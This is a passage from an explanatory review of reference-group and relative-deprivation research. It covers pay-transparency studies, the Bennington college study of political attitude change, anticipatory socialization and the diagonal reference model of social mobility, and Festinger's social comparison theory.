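Later work has mostly extended these findings. In *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation*, Smith, Ryan and colleagues combined 303 effect sizes from 200,578 participants in 31 countries and found stronger effects in more individualistic nations. Because 79 of the 210 studies in the earlier review used American samples, its averages may be too high for less individualistic countries. *Perceived Relative Deprivation Across the Adult Lifespan* cites a separate meta-analysis of 26 studies in which relative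 deprivation had larger effects than objective conditions did.

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Only 12 of the studies in the 2012 review followed people over time, and three were experiments. People who are already depressed may be quicker to notice that others have more, and people who join a protest may learn to see their situation as unfair while they are there. Runciman's argument has the same problem, since narrow comparisons could as easily result from contentment as cause it. To separate cause from effect, researchers need cases in which something outside people's control changed what they knew about others.

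### What happens when people learn each other's pay

In early 2008, after a court decision on the right to know, the *Sacramento Bee* put the salaries of all California state employees on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, used the site for an experiment on University of California staff. According to *Peer Salaries and Job Satisfaction*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, they told a random selection of employees at three campuses about the site. A few days later they surveyed all employees about their use of the site, satisfaction and plans to look for another job.

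A message telling people about the site doubled the share who used it, and the vast majority of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department. Recipients were chosen at random, so a difference between them and the people who didn't get the message is good evidence that the message caused it.

The message lowered satisfaction with pay and with the job among people who earned less than the median for their department and occupation, and made them more likely to say they would look for another job. It did not make people above the median more satisfied. Card and colleagues also found that a person's rank among coworkers mattered more than the size of the pay differences.

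This supports the idea that falling behind hurts more than getting ahead pleases, an extra assumption that Davis's model needed to explain discontent across a whole branch of the Army. Evidence from promotions would be even stronger, because people may react differently to salaries.

The experiment also counts against the idea that narrow comparisons keep people content. The staff compared themselves mainly with colleagues who worked nearby, and the lower earners still became less satisfied. Narrow comparisons might prevent resentment between classes, which was Runciman's main concern, and still cause plenty of dissatisfaction within an office.

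But the study did not show that people felt resentment. Lower earners may have concluded that their department could pay more than they had thought, and started looking elsewhere for practical reasons. The survey also took place only a few days after the message, so it can't show how long the dissatisfaction lasted or how many people left.

Norway's tax records give a longer and much broader test. In 2001 they became easily accessible online, so anyone could look up anyone else's income. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) uses surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare the well-being of richer and poorer Norwegians before and after the change. The gap in happiness between them grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

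A wider gap could mean that the poor became less happy, that the rich became happier, or both. Perez-Truglia suggested that the rich may have learned they were richer than they thought, and the poor that they were poorer. He found some evidence that these changed views of relative income explain part of the effect, though probably not all of it. BloombergQuint's *Making Tax Returns Public Doesn't Always Serve the Public Good* reports that declared incomes also rose by about 3%, probably because people feared being shamed. Norway later ended anonymous searches, and the number of searches fell considerably.

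The Norwegian results give Runciman some support, since better information about incomes affected how poorer people felt compared with richer ones. They don't show whether the poor blamed the system, wanted more redistribution or began to compare themselves with different people. Because Norwegians could look up neighbours and colleagues as easily as millionaires, the gap alone doesn't show which comparisons mattered.

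### The tunnel effect

Learning that others are doing better does not always make people unhappy. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that a small house seems adequate until a palace goes up beside it, and then it seems no better than a hut. In 1973 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the palace can instead make its neighbours happier, at least for a while, if they take it as a sign that they will soon have one too.

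Hirschman illustrated this with a traffic jam in a tunnel that has two lanes going the same way. A driver is stuck in the left lane when the cars in the right lane start to move. He is still stuck, but he feels better because he assumes the jam has cleared and his lane will be next. If only the right lane keeps moving, he begins to suspect something is wrong. Eventually he is furious and may try to force his way across. Hirschman called the initial hope the "tunnel effect".

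Another person's success therefore lowers satisfaction by widening the gap, but it can also raise satisfaction by leading people to expect that they will do better too. Suppose the richest person's income in Yitzhaki's example rises from 110 to 150. The deprivation score of the person with an income of 40 rises from 17.5 to 27.5. But if she thinks the raise means her own income will soon go up, she may be happier than before. The formula can't represent this because it includes only current incomes.

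Hirschman used the idea to explain why people in developing countries may tolerate rising inequality at first and then turn against it, sometimes suddenly. They are hopeful because they believe their turn will come, but they lose that hope if they wait too long. They may never have it if the people who advance come from a different ethnic group, region or class, because those left behind don't see that success as information about their own prospects. Hope also fades if people decide that the winners cheated or had connections.

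Under Runciman's feasibility condition, people don't feel deprived of something they think they could never have. But people who are confident of getting it soon may not resent waiting either. Resentment is most likely when people think they could and should have something but no longer expect to get it. In Folger's model, too, people resent their situation only when they see little prospect of it improving soon.

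Under the tunnel effect, seeing comrades promoted should have encouraged the air corpsmen who were still waiting, so the effect is consistent with the Army results only if that hope had already worn off. The lower-paid staff in California also became dissatisfied. They might have seen their colleagues' salaries as a sign of what they would earn later, but a long-serving employee who finds that people in the same job earn more has little reason to expect to catch up.

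Resentment may make hope harder to recover. In seven studies, one of which drew on more than 90,000 people in 60 countries, Ongis and Davidai (2021) found that feeling personally deprived encourages the belief that one person can succeed economically only at others' expense. This held regardless of household income, political ideology or the class people said they belonged to. Someone who believed this would see other people's progress as the reason for their own lack of it.

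## How a group's standards become a person's own

People take opinions, values and standards of conduct from groups, which Kelley called the normative function. They can also compare themselves with a group without adopting its opinions. For example, an employee may become dissatisfied when she learns that her colleagues earn more.

When a young woman from a conservative family arrives at a liberal college, she may start to think of herself as one of the people there, or at least want to be one. From what they say and take for granted, she forms a picture of what they believe. She then changes what she says, does or thinks. Her new friends approve or disapprove, and when she is alone she can still imagine how they would react.

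The steps don't always come in this order. A student may like her college because she already agreed with it, as was often true of Hartley's students. People who want information can skip identification. *Reference Groups* suggests that they may choose a group for its expertise without feeling any bond with it, as when a farmer follows the advice of crop scientists.

People can also change their opinion on an issue without changing their values. According to *Party over policy*, a paper on persuasion, a reference group's judgments give an issue its social meaning, which is how well it seems to fit the group's shared values. Suppose the student has always thought of public relief as a reward for idleness. If her friends describe it as help for people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own, she may come to support it while valuing hard work as much as ever.

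### Going along with a norm and believing in it

A person who does what a group wants may still privately disagree, which is called public compliance, or may change their own view, which is called private acceptance. Kelman noted in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (1953) that psychologists had studied what makes people conform but knew very little about whether conforming changes their attitudes.

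The power to reward and punish can produce compliance, but it works best when somebody is watching. An employer who sacks union supporters can keep the rest quiet at work but can't control how they vote in a secret ballot. What French and Raven called referent power depends instead on a person's identification with the group, so it can affect people who are alone or far from the group.

Many groups can both enforce their standards and make members want to adopt them. A family can punish a child and also be the people she most wants to resemble, a combination that *Reference Groups* calls "unbeatable". Groups with power over their members can also shape their attitudes through years of upbringing or training.

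Punishment from people one doesn't identify with can have the opposite effect. Newcomb's father was a minister in rural Ohio who attacked the Ku Klux Klan from the pulpit and at times supported pacifism. *Theodore Mead Newcomb* (Converse, 1994) recounts that neighbours sometimes ostracised the family, which brought its members closer together.

One way to distinguish acceptance from compliance is to take the group away and see what people do. Sherif did this in a 1936 experiment described by Forsyth. In a dark room, a fixed point of light appears to move, and people can only guess how far. Over 100 trials alone, most people settled on their own average, usually between one and ten inches. When Sherif put them in groups of two or three, their estimates converged. When he tested them alone again, they kept to the group's pattern, though most said the others had not influenced them.

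Later researchers planted a confederate in a group to give exaggerated estimates, then gradually replaced the group's members. The newcomers adopted the exaggerated norm from those who remained. In most cases the group did not develop a more reasonable norm until its membership had changed five or six times.

The participants had clearly accepted the norm, but probably not because they identified with the group. They were judging something unimportant, and other people's guesses were the only information they had. The experiment shows that people can absorb a norm without noticing, but they may not give up a moral or political belief as easily as a guess about a light.

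In *Adolescent attitudes and behavior in their reference groups within different sociocultural settings*, Sherif and Sherif studied groups that mattered more to their members. Observers spent six to twelve months with each of four dozen groups in eight cities. Each group had four to twelve teenage boys, who did not know anyone was studying them. If the boys kept to a norm without any threat of punishment, the researchers took that as one sign that it was established. This is weaker evidence of acceptance than Sherif's test, because a boy may go along with his friends to keep their good opinion even if nobody threatens him.

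### The Bennington study

Newcomb began teaching in 1934 at Bennington College, a new, experimental women's college in Vermont with about 250 students. Most of the students came from wealthy families, and many from deeply conservative ones. The president was a liberal social scientist, and the faculty were eager to acquaint students with the contemporary world. Newcomb saw that students graduated with very different politics from those they arrived with, and from 1935 to 1939 he studied how this happened.

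*Student Thought Analyzed*, Mintz's report in the University of Michigan's student newspaper, gives Newcomb's own account of the work. Newcomb gave every student an attitude questionnaire three or four times a year, and drew on interviews with the students, their counsellors and the college psychiatrist. He used "liberalism" to mean support for the kinds of change that Roosevelt's New Deal introduced, such as public relief.

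The best-known result is a straw vote on the 1936 presidential election. In it, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican, Alfred Landon, to Franklin Roosevelt, compared with only 15% of juniors and seniors.

The straw vote alone doesn't show that anyone changed, because it compares different students, and the older ones could have been more liberal from the start. Newcomb's repeated questionnaires are better evidence. They showed that students became steadily more liberal during college. Conservatives may have been more likely to drop out, but Newcomb thought this was unlikely to have distorted his results.

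Comparable students at nearby Williams and Skidmore entered conservative and left only slightly more liberal, according to Newcomb, so the Depression and the New Deal alone probably don't explain the larger shift at Bennington. The most prominent campus leaders at Williams and Skidmore tended to be conservative. At Bennington, the most popular students were the most liberal, and when Newcomb asked students to choose the five who best represented the college, the more liberal ones consistently got more votes. This suggests that students earned respect by fitting the local norm, whether that norm was liberal or conservative.

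Party loyalty seems to have changed less than opinions did. *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008), a set of political science reading notes, also summarises a 1991 book on the Bennington women by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb. It reports that about 60% of the women from conservative families stayed Republican, while about 90% of those from liberal families stayed liberal. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the straw vote should not be read as a wholesale conversion.

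All the students belonged to the college, so membership can't explain why only some of them changed. Newcomb's interviews and personality data suggest that they differed in how they related to the college. Those who changed most wanted to get on with people there, were good at it, and were relatively independent of their parents. Some of those who changed little disliked the college community or were absorbed in their own concerns. Others were strongly attached to their families, and presumably kept them as their reference group.

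This evidence is better than inferring a student's reference group from her politics, but it doesn't show which way the influence ran. Students who took part in college life may have become liberal because they wanted approval, or liberal students may have made friends more easily and so taken part more. Both could easily happen to the same student. If she expresses a mildly liberal opinion and people warm to her, she has a reason to spend more time with them.

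Adolescents commonly shift from family towards people their own age. Sherif and Sherif describe an experiment by Prado in which 50 boys, all of whom preferred their father to their mother, watched their father and their best friend throw darts and guessed each one's score. Boys aged 8 to 11 tended to overestimate their father's performance, while those aged 14 to 17 underestimated it compared with their friend's. The difference between a boy's errors about his father and his friend averaged +2.35 points for the younger boys and −3.64 for the older ones, on a scale from 0 to 24. This suggests that friends gain standing relative to fathers, although it doesn't show that the older boys had adopted their friends' values.

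Sherif and Sherif also found that teenagers' standards of success depended on where they lived. In 1959 they asked boys how much a person needed to earn each week. In the richest area, the median answer was $59 for barely enough to live on and $318 for being "really well off". Among Spanish-speaking boys in the poorest area, the medians were $35 and $83. The two groups differed much more about wealth than about subsistence, perhaps because everyone has to cover food and rent. But the boys may have been realistic about the jobs open to them, so the figures don't show that they took these standards from their friends.

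### Did the new attitudes last?

Leaving college was a similar test to Sherif's, but a much longer one. If the students had only been complying, they could have gone back to their parents' politics once they graduated. Around 1960, Newcomb returned to the women he had studied, who were by then middle-aged. Converse calls the stability of their attitudes "impressive" and says it was as clear among the women who had become liberal at college as among those who arrived liberal.

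When Newcomb died in 1984, he and Alwin were in the late stages of another round of interviews. A grant description on Grantome describes a plan to interview about 400 of the women by telephone and link their answers to the data from the 1930s and 1960s. With three measurements over about fifty years, researchers can distinguish a woman who never changed from one who changed and later changed back, which they can't do with two.

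Political attitudes are often stable. The same reading notes describe a study by David Sears and Carolyn Funk, who used measurements of party identification and ideology taken from 1,272 people four times between 1940 and 1977. The correlation was about 0.80 between one measurement and the next, and 0.65 over the full 37 years. These people were unusually intelligent and lived through a fairly steady period in party politics, so they may have changed less than most. Still, the stability of the Bennington women's attitudes into middle age needs explaining mainly because those attitudes were so different from the ones they grew up with.

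Age may be part of the explanation. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin used repeated interviews with the same Americans in 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980. The results supported the idea that people are very open to political change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less so afterwards. Bennington's liberal community can explain why its students became more liberal. They were also at about that age when they attended, which may explain why they did not change back.

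A harder problem is that the women also chose their later friends and husbands. A graduate who had become liberal could marry a liberal man and make liberal friends. Her attitudes might then last because she had fully accepted them, or because her new group supported them. Statistical adjustment doesn't easily solve this. Comparing only women whose husbands have similar politics removes any influence the college had through the choice of husband, while ignoring the husbands means attributing their influence to the college.

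The same difficulty appears in *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism*, which compared 212 people who took part in the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights project with 118 who applied but did not go. The two groups had looked similar on many measures in their applications, yet the participants remained more politically active over the long term. Taking part also affected whom they married. Those who kept in touch with other volunteers were the most active. Contact may have sustained their commitment, but committed people also had more reason to keep in touch.

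Newcomb's later theory allows for influence in both directions. If a student likes her roommate but they disagree about Roosevelt, the theory predicts that she will feel a strain. She can change her mind about Roosevelt, try to change her roommate's, or come to like her roommate less. To study this, Newcomb followed students in university housing from the time they arrived as strangers, so he could learn their attitudes before they influenced each other. The Bennington follow-ups had no such earlier record of attitudes for the friends and husbands the women met later.

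### Conforming to a norm that people have misread

People follow a group's norms as they perceive them, and they are often wrong about what the norms are. Newcomb asked Bennington students to estimate how many people in each part of the college were politically conservative. Forsyth gives their estimates alongside the results of Newcomb's own attitude measures:

| Group | Actually conservative | First-years' estimate | Seniors' estimate |
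|---|---|---|---|
| First-years | 34% | 52% | 61% |
| Juniors and seniors | 20% | 43% | 30% |
| Faculty | 10% | 39% | 21% |

Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group privately reject a norm but think the others accept it. The first-years came close to this, since about two thirds of them were not conservative, but on average they thought just over half of their class was. It is a mild case because students who weren't conservative may have had no firm opinion rather than rejecting conservatism.

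The students may also have defined "conservative" differently from Newcomb. The seniors' estimate for first-years was 27 points too high by Newcomb's measures, but it nearly matched the 62% who preferred Landon. A different definition can't explain all the errors, though, because first-years thought 43% of the older students were conservative, when only 20% were by Newcomb's measures and only 15% preferred Landon.

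Both sets of students were most accurate about their own group. First-years overestimated conservatism by 18 points for their own class, 23 for juniors and seniors, and 29 for the faculty, but they knew that the older students and the faculty were less conservative than their own class. A first-year who wanted to fit in with the seniors would therefore have become less conservative, but she could have remained more conservative than they were.

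These misperceptions complicate another of Newcomb's findings. First-years thought they agreed with most seniors on 64% of questions, but with most of their own classmates on only 52%. Newcomb concluded that they were using the seniors as their frame of reference. But if a first-year wrongly believed that her own class was mostly conservative, she could feel closer to the seniors without looking up to them.

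Pluralistic ignorance can persist because people see what others do in public but not what they think. A first-year who believes that her classmates are conservative may keep her doubts about Landon to herself. Her classmates hear no doubts and conclude that she supports him, so they keep quiet about their own. Everyone then complies with a norm that few of them accept. The Bennington figures show the misperception, but not whether anyone kept quiet because of it.

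Distant groups are easier to misread because an outsider has fewer chances to discover her mistakes. At Bennington, a first-year student could test her ideas about her classmates by talking to them at dinner. Someone who admires a group she has never met may know it only through the press or self-appointed spokespeople, who can distort its views. Even organised groups don't announce everything they believe, and their members may be least likely to mention the values they take most for granted. *Reference Groups* also mentions groups whose main value is that people should decide for themselves, which makes it awkward for a newcomer to look to them for guidance.

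People who stay attached to a group gradually learn what it stands for. *Reference Groups* suggests that some people may choose nearby groups, or a single person to follow, because their norms are easier to work out. But someone who follows a leader can misread the group if the leader's views aren't typical of it.

### Negative reference groups

People can welcome disapproval from a negative reference group. As valedictorian of his high school class, Newcomb gave a speech attacking the New York State Legislature for refusing to seat two elected socialists. He was pleased that his parents liked the speech and that the principal did not.

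Rejecting a group differs from being indifferent to it. Someone who is indifferent to her parents' politics may happen to disagree with them, but she has no reason to change her mind if they change theirs. Someone who defines herself against them does, and she needs to know what they think in order to oppose it. She can therefore misread their norms just as an admirer can, and reject a view they never held.

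Hyman pointed out that rejecting one's parents doesn't settle whose norms to adopt instead, because there are many ways to differ from them on religion, work or marriage. At Bennington, students who turned away from their parents could adopt the college's norms, and those who disliked the college could rely on their families' norms. In both cases, a positive reference group could supply norms to replace those of the negative one. Newcomb also knew of a few students elsewhere who entered college liberal and became conservative. He thought most of them were reacting against liberal parents who were domineering and dogmatic. If he was right, they were rejecting their parents' behavior at least as much as their parents' beliefs, and conservatism may have appealed to them mainly because it was the most obvious way to disagree.

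The same group can attract some of its members and repel others. W. W. Charters and Newcomb ran experiments that made people more aware of a group they belonged to, expecting its norms to influence them more. *Reference Groups* reports that this sometimes happened, but that the group sometimes served as a negative reference group instead, and that later research put the findings in doubt. If the pattern is real, reminding people that they belong to a group doesn't reliably make them follow its norms, because some of them may already want to distance themselves from it.

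## Adopting the values of a group one hopes to join

People sometimes take on the values of a group before they belong to it, which Robert Merton and Alice Kitt named "anticipatory socialization" in their 1950 essay on the Army surveys. A law student starts to reason like a lawyer, and a clerk who hopes for a management job starts to see wage claims as managers do. Unlike the Bennington students, the clerk has to do this from outside the group.

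A group that someone hopes to join can influence them in a way that other outside groups can't. *Reference Groups* explains that such a group can require some conformity in return for admission, or for a more comfortable welcome. This works as long as the person expects to become a member, even if they are mistaken. For example, a clerk who expects a promotion that will never come can still spend years learning to think like a manager.

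### Privates who agreed with the Army

Merton and Kitt's main example was promotion in the Army. Stouffer's team recorded the attitudes of privates and later checked which had risen in rank. Privates whose attitudes matched the Army's official values were more likely to have been promoted.

Stouffer also compared the attitudes of different ranks at a single point in time, but if sergeants think better of the Army than privates do, that may be because the Army has treated them better. Promotion can't have caused attitudes that soldiers already held before they were promoted.

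But the order of events doesn't show where the attitudes came from. One private may have grown up respecting authority and agreed with the Army from his first day, with no particular wish to become a sergeant. Another may have arrived indifferent and adopted the official view because he wanted to be promoted. A third may have kept his doubts and given whatever answers he thought would help him. All three would give the same answers on a questionnaire, and an officer who liked their attitude might promote them all. Only the second private is an example of anticipatory socialization.

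Officers may also have cared more about competence than about attitudes. A man who is good at soldiering is reprimanded less and probably finds it easier to approve of discipline. His attitudes would then predict his promotion even though they didn't help him get it.

To find out whether ambition changed the men's values, researchers would need to question them on arrival, before they knew what the Army rewarded, and again some months later. They would also have to ask who wanted promotion. If the ambitious men moved towards the official values and the others didn't, that would be good evidence of anticipatory socialization. Without such evidence, calling the sergeants or officers the privates' reference group is circular.

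### Who gains and who loses

Merton was most interested in the consequences of early adoption. His argument is functional, which in sociology means that it concerns what a pattern of behaviour does for the people and groups involved.

Merton saw two benefits for the individual. Adopting a group's values helps a person get in, because members prefer newcomers who share their outlook, and it makes adjustment easier afterwards. A private who already believes in strict discipline will find it less painful to impose it on his former friends after a promotion. The first benefit doesn't depend on how he came to hold that belief, so this part of the argument holds even if most of the conforming privates had always thought that way.

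When a private adopts his officers' values, the other privates may be worse off. They rely on each other for support against their superiors, and a private who takes the officers' side weakens that solidarity. The other privates see him as a nonconformist, even though his officers consider him a model soldier. As they become colder towards him, he has more reason to look to the officers for approval, which makes his comrades trust him even less. The Army as a whole may still benefit, because it gains sergeants who believe in its rules.

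How much a person benefits from adopting the group's values depends on whether he can join it. In an open system, where people can rise, he may lose his old friends but gain a place in the new group. In a closed system, the group he admires won't accept him, and his own group may reject him for admiring it. Sociologists call someone in this position a "marginal man". An example is a colonial clerk whose neighbours think him a snob because he has adopted the manners of a European club that will never admit him.

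*Reference Groups* suggests that identifying with better-off groups may be typical of societies where people often rise, value rising, or believe, rightly or wrongly, that rising is common. The harms Merton described would be greatest where people wrongly believe they can rise, since few would prepare to join a higher group in a society that everyone knows to be closed.

### Are upwardly mobile people isolated?

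Rising in status does seem to harm some people's social lives. Mirande (1973) reports that Ellis and Lane (1967) found upwardly mobile students at a high-status university to be generally isolated. Merton's account of a closed system doesn't quite fit these students, since they had already gained entry, but admission doesn't guarantee social acceptance. Someone promoted into management may have to choose between keeping old friends and trying to win over new colleagues who find those friends embarrassing.

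The isolation may also have come first. Ellis and Lane discuss a "compensatory hypothesis", advanced by psychoanalytically minded social scientists, that people strive for status to make up for a lack of affection in childhood. On this view, a lonely child grows into an ambitious adult who finds it hard to make friends in any class. Mirande describes another study, of unmarried women who lacked close ties and had experienced rejection in the families they grew up in. It could fit either explanation, because the families may have rejected their daughters for rising or given them a reason to rise by rejecting them.

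According to Thompson (1971), upwardly mobile Swedes did not adopt the politics of the class they had joined. Their party choices fell between those of people who had stayed in the lower class and those of people who had always been in the higher one. Americans who rose seemed to behave differently. One explanation was "status rejection", the idea that established members of a class snub newcomers, which Swedes were thought to do more than Americans. If so, newcomers in Sweden had less reason to adopt their new class's politics.

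Bo Anderson, who had surveyed Swedish men and women, thought the difference had more to do with how people learned their politics. A Swede raised in a strongly Social Democratic home might keep voting that way as a manager even if every other manager welcomed him. Thompson also pointed out that scholars had proposed rival explanations of the contrast without confirming the American half. The Swedish pattern is therefore weak evidence about whether a more closed system makes people keep their old politics.

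### When the present group helps

Merton assumes that the old group and the new one make conflicting demands, but the sociologist Eugene Litwak described a case in which a person can join one group only by first becoming a good member of another. *Reference Groups* calls this a "stepping-stone" orientation, because the person values each group as a step towards the next. Such a person can be loyal to the present group while still hoping to leave it.

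A junior doctor who wants to become a consultant can take both her fellow junior doctors and her seniors as reference groups. Her seniors will ask whether she was reliable and whether her colleagues liked working with her, so being loyal to the junior staff helps her get ahead. Her colleagues have little reason to resent her ambition, since most of them share it and everyone expects them to move on.

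Which account fits depends on what superiors reward. A private who wants promotion has a reason to stand by his comrades if officers promote men whom other privates respect. But if officers promote those who report on the others, his ambition conflicts with his loyalty, as Merton expected. Researchers could test this by asking privates whom they trusted most and checking whether those men were later promoted.

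Litwak found that social mobility did not reduce people's contact with their extended families. According to Mirande, Litwak thought that relatives promote mobility by offering support. A working-class mother who wants her son to become a lawyer may be delighted when he starts to talk like one. He has adopted another class's values partly out of loyalty to his own family. This weakens Merton's claim that adopting a group's values before joining it harms the group being left, at least where that group wants its members to leave.

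### Learning attitudes before learning the job

The political scientist Heinz Eulau suggested in 1962 that people can learn a group's attitudes in advance but not its conduct. Someone who wants to be a legislator can come to believe in compromise by reading and listening. She can't learn to steer a bill through a hostile committee that way, because she has little chance to practise and nobody to correct her mistakes. By the same reasoning, a private could share the Army's views on discipline and still be bad at giving orders in his first week as a sergeant.

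Eulau's reasoning also implies exceptions. Student teachers take real classes under supervision, and apprentices do real repairs, so they can learn some of the conduct expected of them before they qualify. The gap between attitudes and conduct should be widest in jobs that outsiders can watch but not try.

Eulau tested the hypothesis twice and later worked on a related question about politicians. *Political Socialization and Political Roles* (Prewitt, Eulau and Zisk, 1966) used evidence from 421 state legislators in four states and 129 city councilmen in 23 cities to compare politicians who had entered politics early in life with those who had entered late. If early experience shaped how politicians approached their work, the two groups should have differed. Prewitt and his colleagues concluded that political experiences in childhood and adolescence mattered less than the pressing demands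 of the job.

This fits Eulau's claim that people learn how to behave in office while they hold it. It also suggests that starting early may have little effect on attitudes to the job. But anticipatory socialization needn't begin in childhood. A businessman who decides at 45 to run for the council might spend the next two years learning to think like a councilman, and the study would count him as a late entrant. The study also covered only politicians who had won office, so it leaves out people who prepared for office but never held it.

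### Measuring the pull of two classes

Much of the research on social mobility compares people's present class (their "destination") with the class they grew up in (their "origin"). Studies of voting have usually found that mobile people vote in a way that falls between the patterns of the two classes. In 1981 Sobel proposed what is now known as the diagonal reference model to estimate where between the two they fall.

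The model uses people who stayed in one class all their lives to show what that class is like. In a table with origins as rows and destinations as columns, these people lie on the diagonal, which gives the model its name. The expected attitude of a mobile person is a weighted average of the two classes' stable members:

expected attitude = w × (average in origin class) + (1 − w) × (average in destination class)

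Suppose people who stay in the working class average 30 on a scale of support for private enterprise, and people who stay in the middle class average 60. If the origin weight w is 0.4, a person who moves from the working class to the middle class has an expected score of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60, or 48. For someone who moves the other way, it is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30, or 42. Mobile people would on average match the stable members of their new class if the weight were 0, and those of their old class if it were 1.

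Earlier models typically included only origin, destination and mobility. Sobel's model also allows other explanatory variables, such as age. Researchers can add a term for any effect of mobility itself. For example, the strain of changing class might make people more conservative than would be expected from either class.

The weight can differ between people who rise and people who fall. Clifford and Heath (1993) applied the model to voting and found that downwardly mobile people were more likely to keep the voting patterns of their original class than people who had risen into the salariat (the professional and managerial class). They suggested that countermobility, a return to one's original class, might explain this. For example, a manager's daughter who takes a factory job at 20 may be back in an office by 35. If such people expect to return, keeping their parents' politics could be a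 kind of anticipatory socialization.

### What the weight does and doesn't measure

A person's mobility is the difference between their destination class and their origin class. Any two of the three determine the third, so their effects are hard to separate. This makes it difficult to read a weight of 0.4 as meaning that 40% of the influence comes from the origin class.

The example above shows the problem. Suppose that a middle-class origin adds *a* points to a person's attitude, a middle-class destination adds *b*, moving up adds *c* and moving down subtracts *c*. Stable members of the middle class score 30 points more than those of the working class, so *a* + *b* = 30. People who rise score 18 more than the stable working class, so *b* + *c* = 18. People who fall score 12 more, so *a* − *c* = 12. Many combinations satisfy all three equations, including these:

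| Effect of origin (*a*) | Effect of destination (*b*) | Effect of moving up (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 0 |
| 17 | 13 | 5 |
| 7 | 23 | −5 |

The rows all give identical attitudes for each of the four kinds of people, so the attitudes alone can't show which row is right. In the top row, moving has no effect and destination matters more than origin, which is the usual reading of a weight of 0.4. In the middle row, origin matters more than destination.

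Fosse and Pfeffer (2025) found that this kind of problem affects real applications. Under plausible assumptions, the diagonal reference model will in many cases push its estimate of the linear effect of mobility (a constant effect for each step up or down) towards zero. Its estimates also depend on the size and sign of the linear effects of origin and destination, often in ways that applied researchers would not expect. An estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that moving between classes has no effect.

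### Three ways to reach the same attitude

Even a perfect estimate of the weight would not show when a person's values changed. Someone who has moved into the middle class and scores 48 could have reached that score in several ways. In the invented figures below, the person begins hoping to rise after age 15 and enters the middle class just after turning 25.

| What happened | At 15 | At 25, before entry | At 35, after entry |
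|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Anticipation | 30 | 48 | 48 |
| Socialization after entry | 30 | 30 | 48 |
| A mixture | 34 | 43 | 48 |

In every case, the person would have the same score in a survey at age 35 and the same weight of 0.4 in the model. Adding a survey at age 25 would identify the person whose attitude changed after joining the group, but only a measurement from before the person wanted to join could distinguish someone who had always held the attitude from someone who adopted it in the hope of joining.

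In the mixed case, the person ends up 18 points above the stable working-class average of 30. If that average stays constant, the person was already 4 points above it at 15, gained 9 more between 15 and 25, and gained the last 5 after entry. Anticipation may not account for all 9 points, because the person may have gone to university during those years, and university may change even people who have no wish to rise.

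Studying people who hoped to enter the middle class but failed would show how much attitudes change without entry. Studying people at the same university who had no such hopes would show how much attitudes change without ambition. The applicants who missed Freedom Summer were like the first group, since they had applied to join but did not take part.

This kind of research is harder to do than a survey of people who have already moved. Fosse and Pfeffer describe a striking increase over the past decade in quantitative studies of mobility effects, almost all based on the diagonal reference model. More of these mobility studies will reveal little about anticipation unless they include data on attitudes before the move.

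### Recruits and midshipmen

The armed forces are a good place to look for such evidence because entry has a clear date and the values are fairly distinctive. *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (2000) reports that American military personnel are above average in patriotism, nationalism, conservatism and traditionalism. Senior officers are more conservative and militant than civilians on many issues. Young men entering the military already differ slightly from civilians.

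That small difference can't result from military training. It could reflect selection or anticipation, since a boy who decides at 15 to enlist has three years to start thinking like a soldier. The more distinctive views of senior officers don't show that service changed them much, either. Officers who dislike military life tend to leave, so selection continues long after entry, and those who reach the top may have been unusual from the start.

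In *Differential Effects of Institutional Socialization on Value Orientations in Naval Academy Midshipmen*, a study of future naval officers, Trainor found that the fit between midshipmen's values and the institution's grew among those with a strong personal identity tied to work and military service. The best predictors of this identity were strong beliefs about work, seeing oneself as an officer, and believing that military service is important. Midshipmen whose values fitted better were also more certain of their career plans and more likely to expect to be in the military at age 30.

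Midshipmen belong to the Academy but aren't yet officers, so they are close to Litwak's stepping-stone case. How much their values changed depended on how strongly they identified with the work they were preparing for, whereas training that affected everyone equally should have changed their values by similar amounts. This fits the idea that anticipating a role makes people more receptive to training. But success may also strengthen identity, since a midshipman who does well and earns praise has good reason to start seeing himself as an officer.

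Much of the selection had already happened by the time these young people became midshipmen, because they had chosen to apply and the Academy had admitted them. The military evidence suggests a small difference on entry and, among midshipmen, later change that varies with identity. It isn't enough to assign percentages to selection, anticipation and socialization after entry, and those percentages would probably differ between occupations. A military academy has years to influence its students, while a political party may see most of its new members only at election time and would have to rely much more on their agreeing with it before they joined.

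## Who is similar enough, and visible enough, to be compared with

A clerk could compare her salary with those of other clerks, her manager, her sister, a film star or a clerk in another country, but she will probably think of only a few of these. Research on how people choose among such people has concentrated on whether others seem similar enough for the comparison to mean something, and whether they come to mind at all.

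### Festinger's similarity hypothesis

The best-known account of similarity is the theory of social comparison that the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1954. Festinger assumed that people want to know whether their opinions are correct and how good their abilities are, and that they use an objective test if there is one. A woman who wonders whether she can lift a suitcase can try it. But no such test will tell her whether she is a good cook or whether capital punishment is wrong, so she compares herself with other people.

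Festinger hypothesized that people choose to compare themselves with others close to their own level. According to the encyclopedia article *Social Comparison Processes*, he reasoned that comparisons with very different people are imprecise and unstable. A club chess player, for example, learns much more about how good she is from playing people of about her own strength than from losing to a grandmaster or beating a beginner.

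Festinger thought that when people stop comparing their opinions with those of someone who holds very different views, they may also become hostile to that person. This is because a disagreement suggests that somebody is wrong, while a difference in ability, such as skill at chess, does not.

Forsyth describes an experiment, published in 1951, in which Stanley Schachter planted three confederates in all-male discussion groups. One always agreed with the majority, one always disagreed, and one disagreed at first but came to agree. The members began by talking to all three equally, but disagreement drew their attention to the two dissenters, and finally to the one who kept disagreeing. In most groups, they kept trying to persuade him until the session ended. But in close-knit groups discussing something relevant to their purpose, members who had come to dislike him largely stopped talking to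 him after persuasion failed.

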